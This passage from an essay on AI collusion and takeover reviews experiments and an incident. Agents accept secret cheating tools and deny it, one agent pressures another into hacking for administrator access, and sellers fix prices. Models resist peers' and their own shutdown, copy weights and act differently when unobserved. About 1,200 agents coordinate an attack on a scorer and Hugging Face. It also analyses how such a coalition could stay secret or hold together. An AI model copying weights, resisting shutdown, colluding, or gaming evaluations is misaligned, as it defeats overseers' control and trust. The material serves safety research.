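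In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) ran an experiment using two four-player games. One is a card game in which players bluff and challenge one another's bluffs. The experimenters offered one player a secret tool, either a private message channel or a supply of strategic hints. If the player accepted, it chose a partner to invite, who could also refuse. The two players got the tool only if both agreed, and there was no stated penalty for refusing. The basic offer described the tool as secret and unfair to the other players.

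Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time, and the other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused. Some models chose their partners poorly. When GPT-4.1 accepted the hints, it chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner 97% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 95% of the time. Claude turned down every invitation, so only 3% and 5% of their attempts led to an alliance. A failed invitation carried no penalty in this experiment, but an agent that proposed a takeover to the wrong partner might expose itself. The board's recruiters had an advantage because they could read a target's earlier messages before approaching it.

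Zeng and Rudzicz then tried a neutral description, which still offered private and exclusive access but no longer called it unfair. They also tested four newer models. The table shows how often models accepted each tool under the two descriptions.

| Model | Channel, "unfair" | Channel, neutral | Hints, "unfair" | Hints, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 58% | 0% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 49% |
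| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 100% | 28% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Wording could also reduce acceptance. When the offer explicitly raised ethical concerns, acceptance among the larger models in the original twelve fell to between 0% and 16%, though three of the small models still accepted more than half the time. Goals also mattered for some models. GPT-4.1 accepted the hints every time when it was instructed to maximise its survival and points, but only 14% of the time without that instruction.

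A model that accepts under the neutral wording may not have chosen to cheat. It might reasonably take a private channel in a bluffing game to be part of the rules, and so fail to notice the unfairness. Zeng and Rudzicz treat refusal as the right answer throughout. Whether the model chose to cheat or failed to notice may not matter much for recruitment, because the recruiter writes the description and has no reason to mention that the plan is unfair or unauthorised. If a model refuses only when someone points out the problem, a recruiter can easily enlist it by leaving the problem out.

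Models can also refuse for reasons that have little to do with fairness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned down fair tools available to every player, whereas Qwen2.5-72B always accepted them. Claude Sonnet 5 refused both neutral offers whenever the prompt mentioned an evaluator, even when told that the evaluator could not see the decision.

The experimenters then asked the newer models whether they had accepted a tool. In 456 follow-ups where a model had accepted a neutral offer, it denied doing so 72 times, and in 65 of those cases it kept the tool. Almost all the denials came when the observer could see the model's answer but not the record of its decision. In that situation, Claude Sonnet 5 denied it every time and Claude Opus 5 never did. Claude Sonnet 5 often denied accepting fair tools as well, so it was not only hiding collusion. Even so, asking an agent whether it has joined something is not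 a reliable way to find out.

Once an alliance had formed, its members made promises and mostly kept them. In the card game, 74% of the messages that allies sent over the secret channel contained an agreement not to challenge each other. Their overall rate of challenges fell from 98% to 31%, and their average score rose from about 10 points a game to about 32. This part of the study used only four small models.

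### One agent pressing another to continue

In these games, an agent that refused was not asked again. The AI security company Irregular tested what can happen when the first agent insists. Its *Emergent Cyber Behavior* describes a simulated company in which a lead agent handles employees' questions and passes the research to an analyst agent. A user asked who the next chief executive would be and when the change would happen, but this information was in a document that the analyst did not have permission to read. The analyst tried to open it, was denied access, apologised and reported that it could not complete the task.

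The lead agent would not accept this. Across several runs, it declared an emergency, claimed that the company's board was furious and ordered the analyst to exploit any weakness it could find. The analyst then found a flaw in the document system, gave itself administrator access and delivered the answer. No human had told either agent to hack anything. The user had asked only for information, and the lead agent appears to have made up the board's anger to pressure the analyst.

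The experiment made this outcome more likely than it would be in a carefully designed system. The lead agent had instructions to be demanding and not to let its subordinates give up, and the analyst had instructions to carry out any task the lead gave it. Irregular argues that real developers often write instructions like these because they make agents more successful. It reports several cases of one agent convincing another to do something malicious, which shows that this can happen but not how often it would.

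The analyst's first response was arguably correct, and an evaluation that stopped there would have recorded a safe refusal. The lead agent changed that response by repeating the demand more urgently, without offering a better argument. An agent trained to be helpful may struggle to tell a superior's repeated demands from a reason to comply.

### How a request resembles an instruction

Developers train agents to do what they are asked, and increasingly to work in teams. In a legitimate team, a subagent should usually treat a message from the lead agent as an instruction, because the lead is passing on what the user wants. An agent that demanded proof of authority for every message would not be very useful.

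Many requests on the board looked much like those messages. Each contained a specific job, its purpose and where the recipient should report. They used words common in ordinary project management, such as "owner" and "assign". But they had no connection to a person with the authority to give the order, and a recipient could not tell this from the text. Wijk and colleagues think that agents may have taken such requests for instructions. OpenAI's training in collaboration could explain this, but the investigation did not cover it. At least one agent saw the difference. It reasoned that its task had not told it to help other agents, and that the board was therefore risky.

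Zeng and Rudzicz's experiment gives a little evidence that apparent authority matters. In their basic offer, they told the models that the secret tool came from the game's designer. When they left this out, GPT-4.1's acceptance rate for the private channel fell from 100% to 52%, and the rate for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, fell from 100% to zero. But most of the other models accepted the channel as readily as before, and GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B still always accepted the hints, so authority cannot be the whole explanation.

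An agent that obeys would also reason differently from one that is persuaded, and the board has examples of both. KAM1196A's first thought was that it should obey the collective, so it seems to have been following orders. EARLY[big] compared what it would lose with what the others would gain, and seems to have needed convincing. Researchers could try to tell the two apart by sending agents the same request with and without a reason, and from senders with and without authority.

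How recruitment works would affect which agents could be drawn into a takeover. If recruiters have to persuade other agents, they need ones whose own aims give them some reason to join. If a request only has to look like an instruction, recruiters could also use agents that have no interest in a takeover and do not know one is under way. Such an agent might approve a change to a monitoring system because another agent asked it to and the request looked like routine maintenance.

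## Why an AI system might side with other AI systems

Some agents on the board knew they were helping other agents do something OpenAI had not authorised, and a few gave up their own chances of passing to help. They had taken a side, unlike an agent that approves a change because it looks like routine maintenance.

At least four reasons are possible. The agents may have expected to gain, cared what happened to their peers, learned in training to treat other agents as teammates, or shared values because they were copies of one model. All four could apply at once, but they would draw different systems into a takeover. A system that helps only when it benefits would join an attempt that looked likely to succeed, while one that helps any AI in trouble might join a hopeless one.

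### Shared interest

The clearest evidence that AI systems will cooperate for profit comes from simulated markets. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) had language models play five sellers and five buyers of an unnamed metal. Each agent's goal was to maximize its company's profit. Sellers valued a lot at $80 and buyers valued it at $100, so competition should have produced a price of about $90. Each agent could trade up to one lot in each of 30 rounds. When a buyer's bid met or exceeded a seller's asking price, they traded at the average of the two. The study compared ten sessions in which each seller could send the other sellers one message per round with ten in which it could not. The prompt did not suggest using the messages to fix prices.

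Sellers that could send messages, all instances of GPT-4.1, planned more coordination in their private reasoning than sellers that could not. On average they asked for more than $90, and their prices grew more alike over the session. Without messages, sellers stopped asking for more than $90 after the first ten rounds. But the attempts to collude had little effect on actual trades. The average trade price was $90.52 with messages and $87.71 without, and the margins of error overlap. The sellers with messages also made less total profit, about $451 compared with $613, probably because buyers turned down many of their prices.

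A similar simulation compared 13 models in markets with three buyers, three sellers and an optional chat channel. Again, the prompt told the agents to maximise profit but not what to use the channel for. Sellers agreed on minimum prices and took turns making the most profitable sale. Another language model read the logs and rated how illegal each agent's conduct was on a ten-point scale. Grok 4 scored seven or more in 75% of its games, Claude Opus 4 in 36%, and Grok 3 Beta, the lowest, in 19%. However, the prompt did not mention a rule against price-fixing, so some agents may have thought price-fixing was a legitimate way to play.

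In both simulations, the buyers that the sellers tried to overcharge were also language models. When the experimenters in the second simulation stopped sellers from messaging each other, some sellers made private deals with buyers to get ahead of rival sellers. The agents sided with whoever could help them make money and showed no sign of loyalty to AI systems in general. A takeover based on this motive would need each participant to expect to benefit, much as in the coordination game.

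The sellers also responded to changes in their incentives. In one of Agrawal and colleagues' experiments, the chief executive warned sellers that management was tracking their average sale price and would decommission any that did not keep up healthy margins. The average trade price rose to $96.26. Total profit was only about $378, but the threat concerned their prices, not how much they sold. Warning the sellers that a regulator was reading their messages lowered the average price to $86.24 when there was no threat from the chief executive, but made almost no difference when there was one.

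The main objection is that agents' behaviour also depends on things that don't affect their interests. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that pricing agents quickly arrived at high prices on their own, partly to avoid starting a price war. But seemingly innocuous phrases in their instructions substantially changed how high the prices went. Such phrases should have little effect on an agent that had simply worked out what paid best.

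Models also differ in ways that their incentives don't explain. In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez tested several ways of overseeing the prices that three newer models set in a market with two sellers. Giving the overseer a veto brought Claude Sonnet 4 down to the competitive price, while GPT-5.4 mini stayed above it under every kind of oversight. Gizmodo's *Studies Show AI Models Love to Share With One Another* describes an experiment in which trading bots formed cartels without being told to and then stopped looking for anything better, which the researchers called "artificial stupidity". Some collusion may therefore be more like a profitable habit than a considered judgement about shared interests.

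### Regard for peers

Self-interest can't easily explain why an agent would help another and get nothing for it. In spring 2026, researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz, led by the computer scientist Dawn Song, reported an experiment on "peer preservation", their term for an AI acting without instruction to stop people from shutting down or deleting another AI. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes the experiment and its results.

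The researchers tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5, GLM-4.7, Kimi-K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. Each model worked for a fictional company called OpenBrain and had a routine job that, if done faithfully, would cause another model to be shut down. In one scenario, it had to mark the other model's answers, which were bad enough that an honest mark would trigger the shutdown. In another, it had to move recent files off a server that was about to close, and the other model's weights were too old to qualify. The model learned about the other model from documents it came across, including a record of how well the two had worked together.

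All seven models protected their peers at significant rates. They inflated marks, edited settings to disable the shutdown, and copied weights to other servers. Some marked honestly only when they thought people were monitoring them. Gemini 3 Flash disabled its peer's shutdown in 99.7% of trials when it had a good history with that peer. Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights in up to 97% of trials, and in one case it changed the file's date so that it would qualify for the move. These rates are among the most extreme results and shouldn't be taken as typical. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted more openly by refusing to do the job, calling the shutdown unethical, and arguing that its peer deserved an appeal.

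The researchers also varied the relationship between the models. Models were much more likely to protect a peer with which they had a good history, but all seven sometimes protected one that had been uncooperative. Most models also protected themselves more when they had a peer. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism 31% of the time when it had a peer, compared with 1% when it did not. Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that its peer would "lose its partner" if Flash were gone.

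According to Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders*, critics argue that the structure of the experiment may have produced this behaviour, and that the models may have recognised the experiment as a simulation. This is plausible, because a model that reads about a trusted colleague and then receives a job that will destroy that colleague has been given the start of a familiar kind of story. John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai pointed out that models learn from human writing, and that humans tend to be protective. Peter Wallich, a researcher at the Constellation Institute, thought the more robust view was that "models are just doing weird things".

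Song's team had addressed one version of this criticism. Google DeepMind had reported in March that models' attempts to save themselves came largely from prompts that stressed the importance of the models' goal, and almost disappeared without such language. Song told Kahn that her team's prompts contained none. The team also ran the weight-copying scenarios in two software tools that companies use to build real agents, and found that Gemini 3.1 Pro still copied weights frequently, although the peer, the company and the threat were still fictional.

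Yujin Potter, one of the researchers, replied that the team had never claimed the models had a genuine motive to preserve their peers, and that the name described only the outcome. This concedes most of the criticism, since the team lists role-play as one possible explanation. The behaviour could still do harm, because a model that copies weights while playing a loyal colleague has still copied them. If the behaviour depends on a particular kind of story, it should be rarer in ordinary work, where such stories seldom come up, but a recruiter could try to trigger it by telling one.

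A later replication with five of the models found the same pattern in most scenarios, although the rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. When the original team reran that model, they also got different results from their first run, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the exact percentages. The replication also makes it less likely that the models were simply confused about their task. In nearly all the cases where Kimi K2.5 protected a peer, an automated classifier found that its reasoning mentioned the conflict with its instructions and included a justification.

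The replication added a test that replaced the AI peer with a human employee whom the company would fire for a low score. Four models protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI. The models seem reluctant to harm a colleague of any kind, which is different from siding with AI systems against people. A system with this disposition might resist the shutdown of another AI, but it might also resist a plan that would hurt the people it works with. Nobody has tested which it would protect if it had to choose between the AI and the people during something as serious as a takeover.

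### What the agents that attacked Hugging Face wanted

The Hugging Face incident provides evidence about motives from outside a designed experiment. Wijk and colleagues ran an automated analysis of 100 agents that joined during the peak hour and tagged every reason each agent seemed to have for joining.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
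| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective, or returning a favour | 21 |

Of the 100 agents, 97 wanted information about the scorer and 21 mentioned helping peers, so at most three can have joined to help others without also being interested in the scorer. The analysis suggested that the main motive was learning about the scorer for around 60% of the agents and finding solutions or other agents' records for roughly 30%. Most of the agents apparently joined because they thought the attack might help them pass, and helping others was at most an additional reason for them.

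But if agents had cared only about passing, many should have left the work to others, because a general way to fool the scorer would have helped even those that had done nothing to find it. Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of such free-riding. The agents did prefer work that would also help with their own tasks, and a small fraction worked only on those. But they often joined whichever project was under way without considering whether it would benefit them. Most gave away their discoveries without asking for anything, and explicit trades were a very small part of the board's activity. JAN183411, which became one of the attack's main coordinators, reasoned that it had a large budget and "can help broader ecosystem".

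This is less generous than it sounds, because many of the agents had no better use for their time. Suppose an agent could raise the chance of finding a general cheat by 0.1 percentage points if it joined the shared work. A purely selfish agent should join only if spending the same time on its own task would raise its chance of passing by less than that. Even a selfish agent would join if its own task were impossible, since working alone would achieve nothing. Agents that had something to lose, such as EARLY[big] with its very large budget, are better evidence of altruism, though even EARLY[big] had first persuaded itself that it would probably fail.

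The investigators did not check the tags in detail. They also warn that the model assisting them often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, which could make the agents seem more public-spirited than they were. Free-riding would also be easy to miss, since an agent that reads the board and just works on its own task attracts little attention.

### Training for teamwork

Reinforcement learning would not normally produce an agent that gives up its own score to help others. If training rewards each agent only for its own result, helping another agent doesn't increase its reward, so training should gradually remove the habit. One possible explanation for agents that do help others is that developers have also rewarded agents for working together. OpenAI states that agents are meant to be isolated in most of its training and testing, but that for a fraction of samples it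 lets models delegate work to other agents, which can then communicate with one another.

This could teach a model to treat any agent's request as legitimate, which may be why agents on the board acted on requests from strangers.

Training could also teach a model to care about other agents' results. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, has argued that the risk of an AI takeover depends heavily on whether instances will accept less approval from their overseer so that another instance can get more. Instances that would do this might also help one another deceive overseers, undermine safety tests or coordinate a coup. If instances never interacted during training, selection would discourage this behavior, because helping another instance would reduce an instance's own reward without benefiting it. But companies will want their AI workers to help one another for the same reason they want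 their employees to.

Shlegeris considers several ways to train for this. A developer could let instances give one another part of their own rewards in return for help. This would encourage them to be honest with one another, but would not obviously make them care about one another. The overseer could instead estimate how much each instance had helped the others and reward it for that. Even with this method, he expects AI systems to become far more cooperative than workers at big companies.

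The method that worries him most is very simple. Whenever two instances interact, each would automatically get a small share of the other's reward, perhaps 3%.

An agent that gave others' success so small a share of the weight it gave its own would be almost entirely selfish when working with one partner, but it could still be willing to sacrifice itself for a large group. By the same calculation as for volunteers on the board, an agent that valued every other agent's success at 3% of its own should give up a 50% chance of passing for an experiment that raised the chances of 1,200 others by about 1.4 percentage points each.

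If Shlegeris is right, AI systems could collude even if none of them had deceived its developer during training. Developers would have created the tendency because cooperative agents are more useful, but he is unsure how much more useful they are. Human colleagues help one another partly because they know different things, while instances of one model mostly know the same things.

The main objection is that teamwork doesn't have to generalise this far. Most employees help their colleagues with work but wouldn't help them steal from the company. Training might likewise teach a model to help only with the jobs its developer assigns. At least one agent on the board did notice that nobody had told it to help the others. There is also no public evidence that OpenAI rewarded agents for one another's results. Its account covers delegation and communication, but a model could learn both while caring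 only about its own score.

A habit of obeying other agents cannot explain peer preservation either, because the peer in those scenarios did not ask for help and the user's instructions conflicted with protecting it. A replication of the study also tested a small open model, OLMo-3-7B, at three successive stages of its later training. The total rate of protective behaviour hardly changed, although the model shifted from copying weights towards behaving differently when unobserved. Whatever caused the behaviour in this model was therefore already present at the first of these stages. It would be more informative to compare two versions of a large model that differed only in whether they had trained in teams, but only a developer could easily do this.

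### Similar values among copies

Copies of a model start with the same values from training, and models with a common origin may share many values. Nearly all the agents that attacked Hugging Face were instances of one model. The Cooperative AI Foundation infers from the incident that misalignment can be highly correlated across instances. If something one instance reads or experiences during a task leads it to misbehave, others are likely to misbehave too. A large group could then start misbehaving quite suddenly, even if its members had no lasting aim that conflicted with their developer's.

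Values can also pass from one model to another. Gizmodo describes a study in which a model that liked owls generated number sequences and code snippets for training a second model. The researchers filtered out every reference to owls, but the second model came to like owls anyway. More worrying traits spread the same way, including a tendency to call for the end of humanity. The effect appeared only when the two models had the same base model. Developers often train new models on the output of older ones, so a family of models could come to share an aim that nobody gave them deliberately.

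However, agents that behave alike may want different things, as Carlsmith's cloned egoists do. Each agent on the board wanted to pass its own task, so copies could join an attack at the same moment for the same selfish reason. Their shared values would give them a reason to support one another only if they valued some outcome in the world, regardless of who brought it about.

AI systems don't need a common origin to cooperate, either. The few GPT-5.6 Sol agents in the attack worked alongside the rest. Agrawal and colleagues also tested a mixed group of three GPT-4.1 sellers and two Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers. It made about $638 in profit, compared with $603 for a group of only GPT-4.1 sellers and $536 for a group of only Claude sellers. These differences are well within the margins of error, but there is no sign that sellers needed to be copies to do well together.

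Researchers could separate shared values from the other explanations by giving an agent a chance to help another agent when doing so would lower the helper's score. The other agent would not ask for help and could never return it, which would rule out obedience and shared interest. The researchers would then vary whether the other agent was a copy and whether it was working towards an outcome that the first agent wanted.

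| If the agent acts from | Copy, same aim | Copy, opposed aim | Different model, same aim | Different model, opposed aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regard for peers | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Shared values | Helps | Refuses | Helps | Refuses |
| Loyalty to copies | Helps | Refuses or helps less readily | Refuses | Refuses |
| Shared interest | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

The middle two cases help distinguish shared values from loyalty to copies. An agent that acts on shared values should help a different company's model that has the same aim and refuse to help a copy that has a different one. An agent loyal to its copies should never prefer the other company's model, though it might hesitate to help a copy work against the agent's own aim. This experiment can't distinguish regard for peers from a general habit of helping learned through teamwork, so researchers would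 still need to compare models trained with and without teamwork.

Experimenters would also have to rule out the possibility that an agent helps a copy only because it expects the copy to make the same choice. In public-goods games, where each player can contribute to a fund that benefits everyone, models have sometimes cooperated more when told that the other players were copies of themselves. Experimenters could remove this reason for helping by making it clear that the other agent had already made all its choices.

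The hardest part would be finding an outcome that the agent really wanted. Asking it would not be enough, because models describe themselves unreliably. Researchers could train a model to want something harmless, such as a particular design for a simulated city, and see which agents it helped. This would show whether a shared aim can lead models to take sides, but not whether the models that companies use share such an aim. If they did, the same result could satisfy them all, whereas AI systems with different aims would have to agree on how to divide what they gained.

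## What would break up a coalition of AI systems

A coalition of AI systems could split over how to share the gains. It could also fall apart much earlier, most simply if one member told a human.

### How long a plan could stay secret

Suppose that organisers invite agents into a plan, and each invited agent has a probability p of reporting it to a person. If the agents decide independently, the probability that no agent has reported the plan after k invitations is (1 − p)^k. The table gives this probability for several values of p and k. In the last column, k is roughly the number of agents that attacked Hugging Face.

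| Chance that each agent reports | 10 invitations | 100 invitations | 700 invitations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 93% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 50% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | under 0.1% |

A plan that needs only a few agents with the right permissions would probably stay secret in all of these cases, but the secrecy of a plan that needs hundreds would depend heavily on p. Even a refusal that goes unreported makes secrecy less likely, because the organisers must then invite another agent, which might report them. If a plan needs 100 participants and half of the invited agents accept, the organisers must send about 200 invitations, and with p at 1% the chance of secrecy falls from 37% to 13%. An appeal on a message board is riskier because it in effect invites every reader at once.

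A report matters only if someone acts on it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that one of the company's teams saw an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled July's security incident did not know the board existed. If people acted on only half of all reports, a p of 1% would in effect be 0.5%, and a plan would have a 61% chance of surviving 100 invitations. But people can also discover a plan without an informer. On 19 July, OpenAI's security monitoring flagged unusual activity involving Artifactory credentials, and the next day staff connected it to the attack on Hugging Face.

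### What the silence on the board means

In the Hugging Face incident, about 1,200 agents used the board and, as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, none of them alerted a human. If the agents had decided independently, and each had had a 0.25% chance of reporting, there would have been about a 5% chance of seeing no reports. Under that assumption, we can be 95% confident that each agent's chance of reporting was below about 0.25%. Even at that limit, a plan would have only a 17% chance of going unreported after 700 invitations.

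But the agents were not independent. About 95% were instances of one model, and they were all reading a board where other agents were carrying on as if nothing were wrong. If a correlation of 0.3 made the 1,200 agents equivalent to only about 3.3 independent ones, as in the earlier illustration, the same method would show only that p is below about 60%. The incident is fairly good evidence about how one model behaved in one situation, but very weak evidence about AI systems in general.

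Similarity also changes the odds of keeping a secret. Suppose 99 models in 100 would never report a plan, and every copy of the remaining model always would. The average p is still 1%, but a plan that involves only copies of one randomly chosen model now has a 99% chance of surviving 700 invitations, instead of less than 0.1%. Organisers who recruit their own copies may do even better, since they can guess how the copies will react from how they would react themselves. Recruiting several different models makes it more likely that one of them will report the plan.

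The search may have missed some cases. Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol look for agents that considered or tried alerting humans. It returned ten candidates, but some were false alarms, which left three to six agents that had considered it. A similar search for falsified records missed several real cases, including one by PHASEONE10841, the agent that founded the board. A little under 10% of the agents' activity on the board was also missing from the transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, so the investigators could not rule out that it was misleading them. Still, the search seems more likely to have missed agents that thought about reporting than to have missed a successful report, which would probably have left a trace with whoever received it.

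The agents that considered reporting gave different reasons for not doing so. One considered reporting exposed credentials but decided that this was not its task. Another recognised a major security breach and wondered whether it could notify anyone, but noted that there was no user. A third concluded that it couldn't report the problem externally. None of them then looked for a way to report.

The lack of an obvious reporting route therefore matters a great deal, but it can't be the whole explanation. These agents belonged to a group that had broken out onto the internet and found login details for an email account, so some of them could probably have reached a person if they had tried. They put far more effort into getting past the scorer than into reaching one. Nobody knows how many would have reported the attack if their instructions had included a way to report it.

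Some agents took their concerns to the board instead. One saw a private key in some logs, presumably because another agent had exposed it, and called on the other agents to contain the problem urgently. Others left. OpenAI quotes one that judged the attack "clearly unethical" and decided not to take part, and another that recognised it as infrastructure hacking and declined. Reporting is a bigger threat to a coalition than quietly leaving, because it could end the coalition rather than just remove one member.

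According to OpenAI, a few agents went further than leaving and took destructive actions to stop the transfer of private data. Members of a coalition can therefore sabotage it even if none of them informs on it.

### Impersonation and signed messages

Agents on the board also had to judge whether a message came from the agent it named. One pointed out that anyone could post under any name. The impersonation on 13 July was an accident, but a hostile agent or a human who had found the board could have done the same deliberately.

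At 07:33 UTC that day, about half an hour after the accident, an agent called CDA23 posted a public key. A public key is a number that an agent publishes to match one it keeps secret. The agent signs each message with the secret number, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. CDA23 was coordinating much of the day's work, and Wijk and colleagues think it posted the key so that agents could prove who they were when they told others to stop or go ahead. Within two and a half hours, 19 agents had posted keys. By the end of the day they had signed 429 messages, 90 of them from CDA23.

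A signature showed that a message came from whoever had posted the key, but nothing showed that this agent was entitled to the name it used. At least one agent also seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

Even a perfect scheme for verifying members would keep out only impostors, not genuine members who intended to inform on the others or cheat them. To detect those members, the agents would need evidence about one another's aims, which is much harder to get.

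Distrust can also make agents share less. One agent considered keeping a method off the board until it had read the data it wanted, because if many other agents rushed to use the method, someone might fix the flaw it relied on. This worry was sensible, and more agents would probably have it if getting caught could ruin the plan. But if many agents kept their best discoveries to themselves, the group would lose much of the benefit of pooling them.

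### Holds and vetoes

The board's rules for shared work, such as HOLD and VETO, depended entirely on agents choosing to follow them, and sometimes they did. When JAN183411, a coordinator of the attack, asked the others to hold while it prepared to copy a dataset from Hugging Face, other agents reasoned that they should respect the request and wait for permission.

At other times agents ignored one another's requests and holds. One agent complained that OURC817C had ignored requests to pause and that its constant output was blocking a shared queue. Another announced a HOLD on a repository, then found that someone had overwritten the code, so that a planned job would run the wrong version. It could not tell whether the culprit was reckless or malicious, and decided to restore the code and post a VETO. A third noticed that many agents were violating a hold but kept observing it itself. There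 was no way to punish any of this on the board.

These quarrels arose because the agents needed the same queue or repository. They had much less reason to quarrel over information, since an agent that learned how to fool the scorer lost nothing when others learned it too. Control over computers, money or weapons is more like the queue, so the agents' generally good relations on the board are weak evidence about how agents would treat one another once they had such things to divide.

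In the clearest case of the group restraining a member, a veto stopped an agent from emailing the owner of a private dataset. But according to OpenAI, that agent had itself raised the concern about social engineering, so it already had doubts before the veto.

Messages from peers could also remove an agent's doubts. Another agent wanted to run code on Hugging Face's systems, but paused because it thought it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. When a different agent posted GO and set a six-minute deadline, the paused agent took this as authorisation and continued. Neither the agent that posted GO nor the one that vetoed the email had any real authority, but other agents complied with both.

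A group that works like this is easy to disrupt, because a confident message from an outsider or a dissenter might stop it, but it is also easy to restart. In practice, the disorder slowed the agents down without preventing the attack. OpenAI has since concluded that its agents are not discerning enough about whom they work with, and is building training environments that teach them to distrust unauthorised instructions. If this works, agents should be harder to recruit and harder for any coordinator to direct.

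### Would AI systems with different aims stay allied?

Nearly all of the agents on the board were copies of one model, and they had much the same goals. A takeover might instead involve AI systems from rival companies, with conflicting aims. Some people think that if AI systems that are misaligned with humans are also misaligned with one another, developers could improve safety by having them supervise each other and rewarding them for exposing plots.

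*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* rejects this idea. It first gives two technical arguments about AI systems much more capable than people. Such systems might reason so similarly that each could predict, without communicating, whether the others would keep a bargain. They might also jointly build a successor whose values were a weighted mixture of their own, and hand everything over to it. Humans could not join because they would not know how to check what the successor valued.

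The essay's main argument depends on neither assumption. It compares humans to a tribe that tries to play two colonial powers off against each other. The two powers hate each other more than they hate the tribe, but they negotiate with each other constantly and with the tribe only occasionally. Each power soon learns what the tribe has offered the other and uses it as a bargaining chip. The tribe loses because the powers eventually find a settlement that suits them both better than anything it could propose.

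The comparison is useful but not conclusive, because smaller powers have sometimes succeeded at this. The Iroquois Confederacy, for example, preserved much of its independence for decades by balancing Britain against France. AI systems also might not communicate better with one another than with people, since they learn largely from human language. The board is some evidence that they would, because agents there exchanged tens of thousands of messages in a shorthand that human investigators struggled to follow. But those agents were mostly copies of one another, and systems from rival companies might understand each other less easily.

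A commenter on the essay predicts instead that AI systems partly aligned with humans would form one coalition, with humanity's interests as a natural focal point, and that misaligned systems would form another in response. The commenter compares the two to the Allies and the Axis in the Second World War, and suggests that the Axis powers would have fought one another if they had won. This argument depends on at least some powerful systems being partly aligned.

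Misaligned allies might attack each other before they had won. Suppose that two AIs would certainly take over if they cooperated to the end, and that each would then have a 50% chance of defeating the other. If only one attacked its ally early, it would have a 60% chance of ending up in control and its ally 10%. If both attacked early, each would have only a 20% chance, because humans would probably stop them. Each AI would do better by attacking early, whatever it expected the other to do. Both would therefore attack early, and each would have a 20% chance of ending up in control instead of 50%.

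This conclusion depends on the loser getting nothing. If the AIs could reliably divide the gains, neither would need to gamble on a fight, and an AI that could satisfy most of its aims with a modest share would have a strong reason to avoid fighting. A reliable division would depend on whether they could trust each other to keep to it.

### Promises and bargaining power

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario about the future of AI. In the version that ends badly, the leading American and Chinese projects both build misaligned AI systems, which make a deal with each other and take over. In a debate that July, Buterin (2025) objected in *My response to AI 2027* that the scenario underestimates how well everyone else could defend themselves. He argued that if the strongest AI could transform the world's economy by 2030, the second strongest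 could help protect people from it. Kokotajlo (2025) replied in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that all the leading AI systems might be misaligned by then, so nobody would have a trustworthy one to build the defences.

In the discussion that followed, Tom Davidson asked why misaligned AI systems would collude with one another rather than with a group of humans. A single faction that sided with humans could expose all the others. He also thought humans could make more believable promises, because they can use legal institutions they intend to uphold. AI systems planning a takeover would be preparing to lie and break the law, which is a poor basis for trust. He compared them to revolutionaries, who often turn on one another after undermining the rule of law.

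Lukas Finnveden answered that the AI systems would try to ensure that each of them still had bargaining power after the takeover, so they would not have to rely on promises. For example, each might keep control of factories or weapons that the others needed or feared, so that betraying an ally would harm the betrayer. Finnveden added that he would consider a coordinated takeover meaningfully less likely if someone could show that this was very difficult to arrange.

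AI systems in a coalition may well find it difficult to keep a balance of power among themselves. They would have to set up the balance while humans could still notice, and it would have to last. If one ally expected to become much more powerful than the others, it could not easily convince them that it would honour the bargain later, and they might prefer to act against it while they still could. States sometimes go to war over the same problem when a rival is growing quickly, but they also often find ways to live together.

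Humans might try to break up the alliance by offering one member a larger share. One participant in the discussion imagined three misaligned AIs that planned to divide everything equally, and suggested that humanity could offer one of them 80% to help defeat the other two. An AI that was certain of getting its third from the alliance should accept if it thought there was more than about a 42% chance that the humans would win and keep their promise, because a 42% chance of getting 80% is worth about as much as a guaranteed third. Finnveden doubted that humans would credibly offer that much. Giving away such a large share would also be a very poor result for humanity, even if it prevented something worse.

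Thane Ruthenis made a more basic objection, that humans cannot enforce an agreement with a superintelligence or check that it is genuine, so the superintelligence would betray them as soon as it no longer needed them. Ruthenis argued that asking it for verification tools would not help, because it could design them to mislead. Finnveden also worried that humans might eventually be unable to judge which of several AI factions was telling the truth. Davidson thought some evidence would still be easy to understand, such as proof that a model had tried to copy its weights out of the company.

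The two sides are partly talking about different systems. Ruthenis's objection is strongest when an AI is beyond human control, while Davidson's argument works best when humans can still check an accusation and protect whoever made it. Humans who want to divide a coalition by making offers would do better to make them early.

### Paying AI systems to inform

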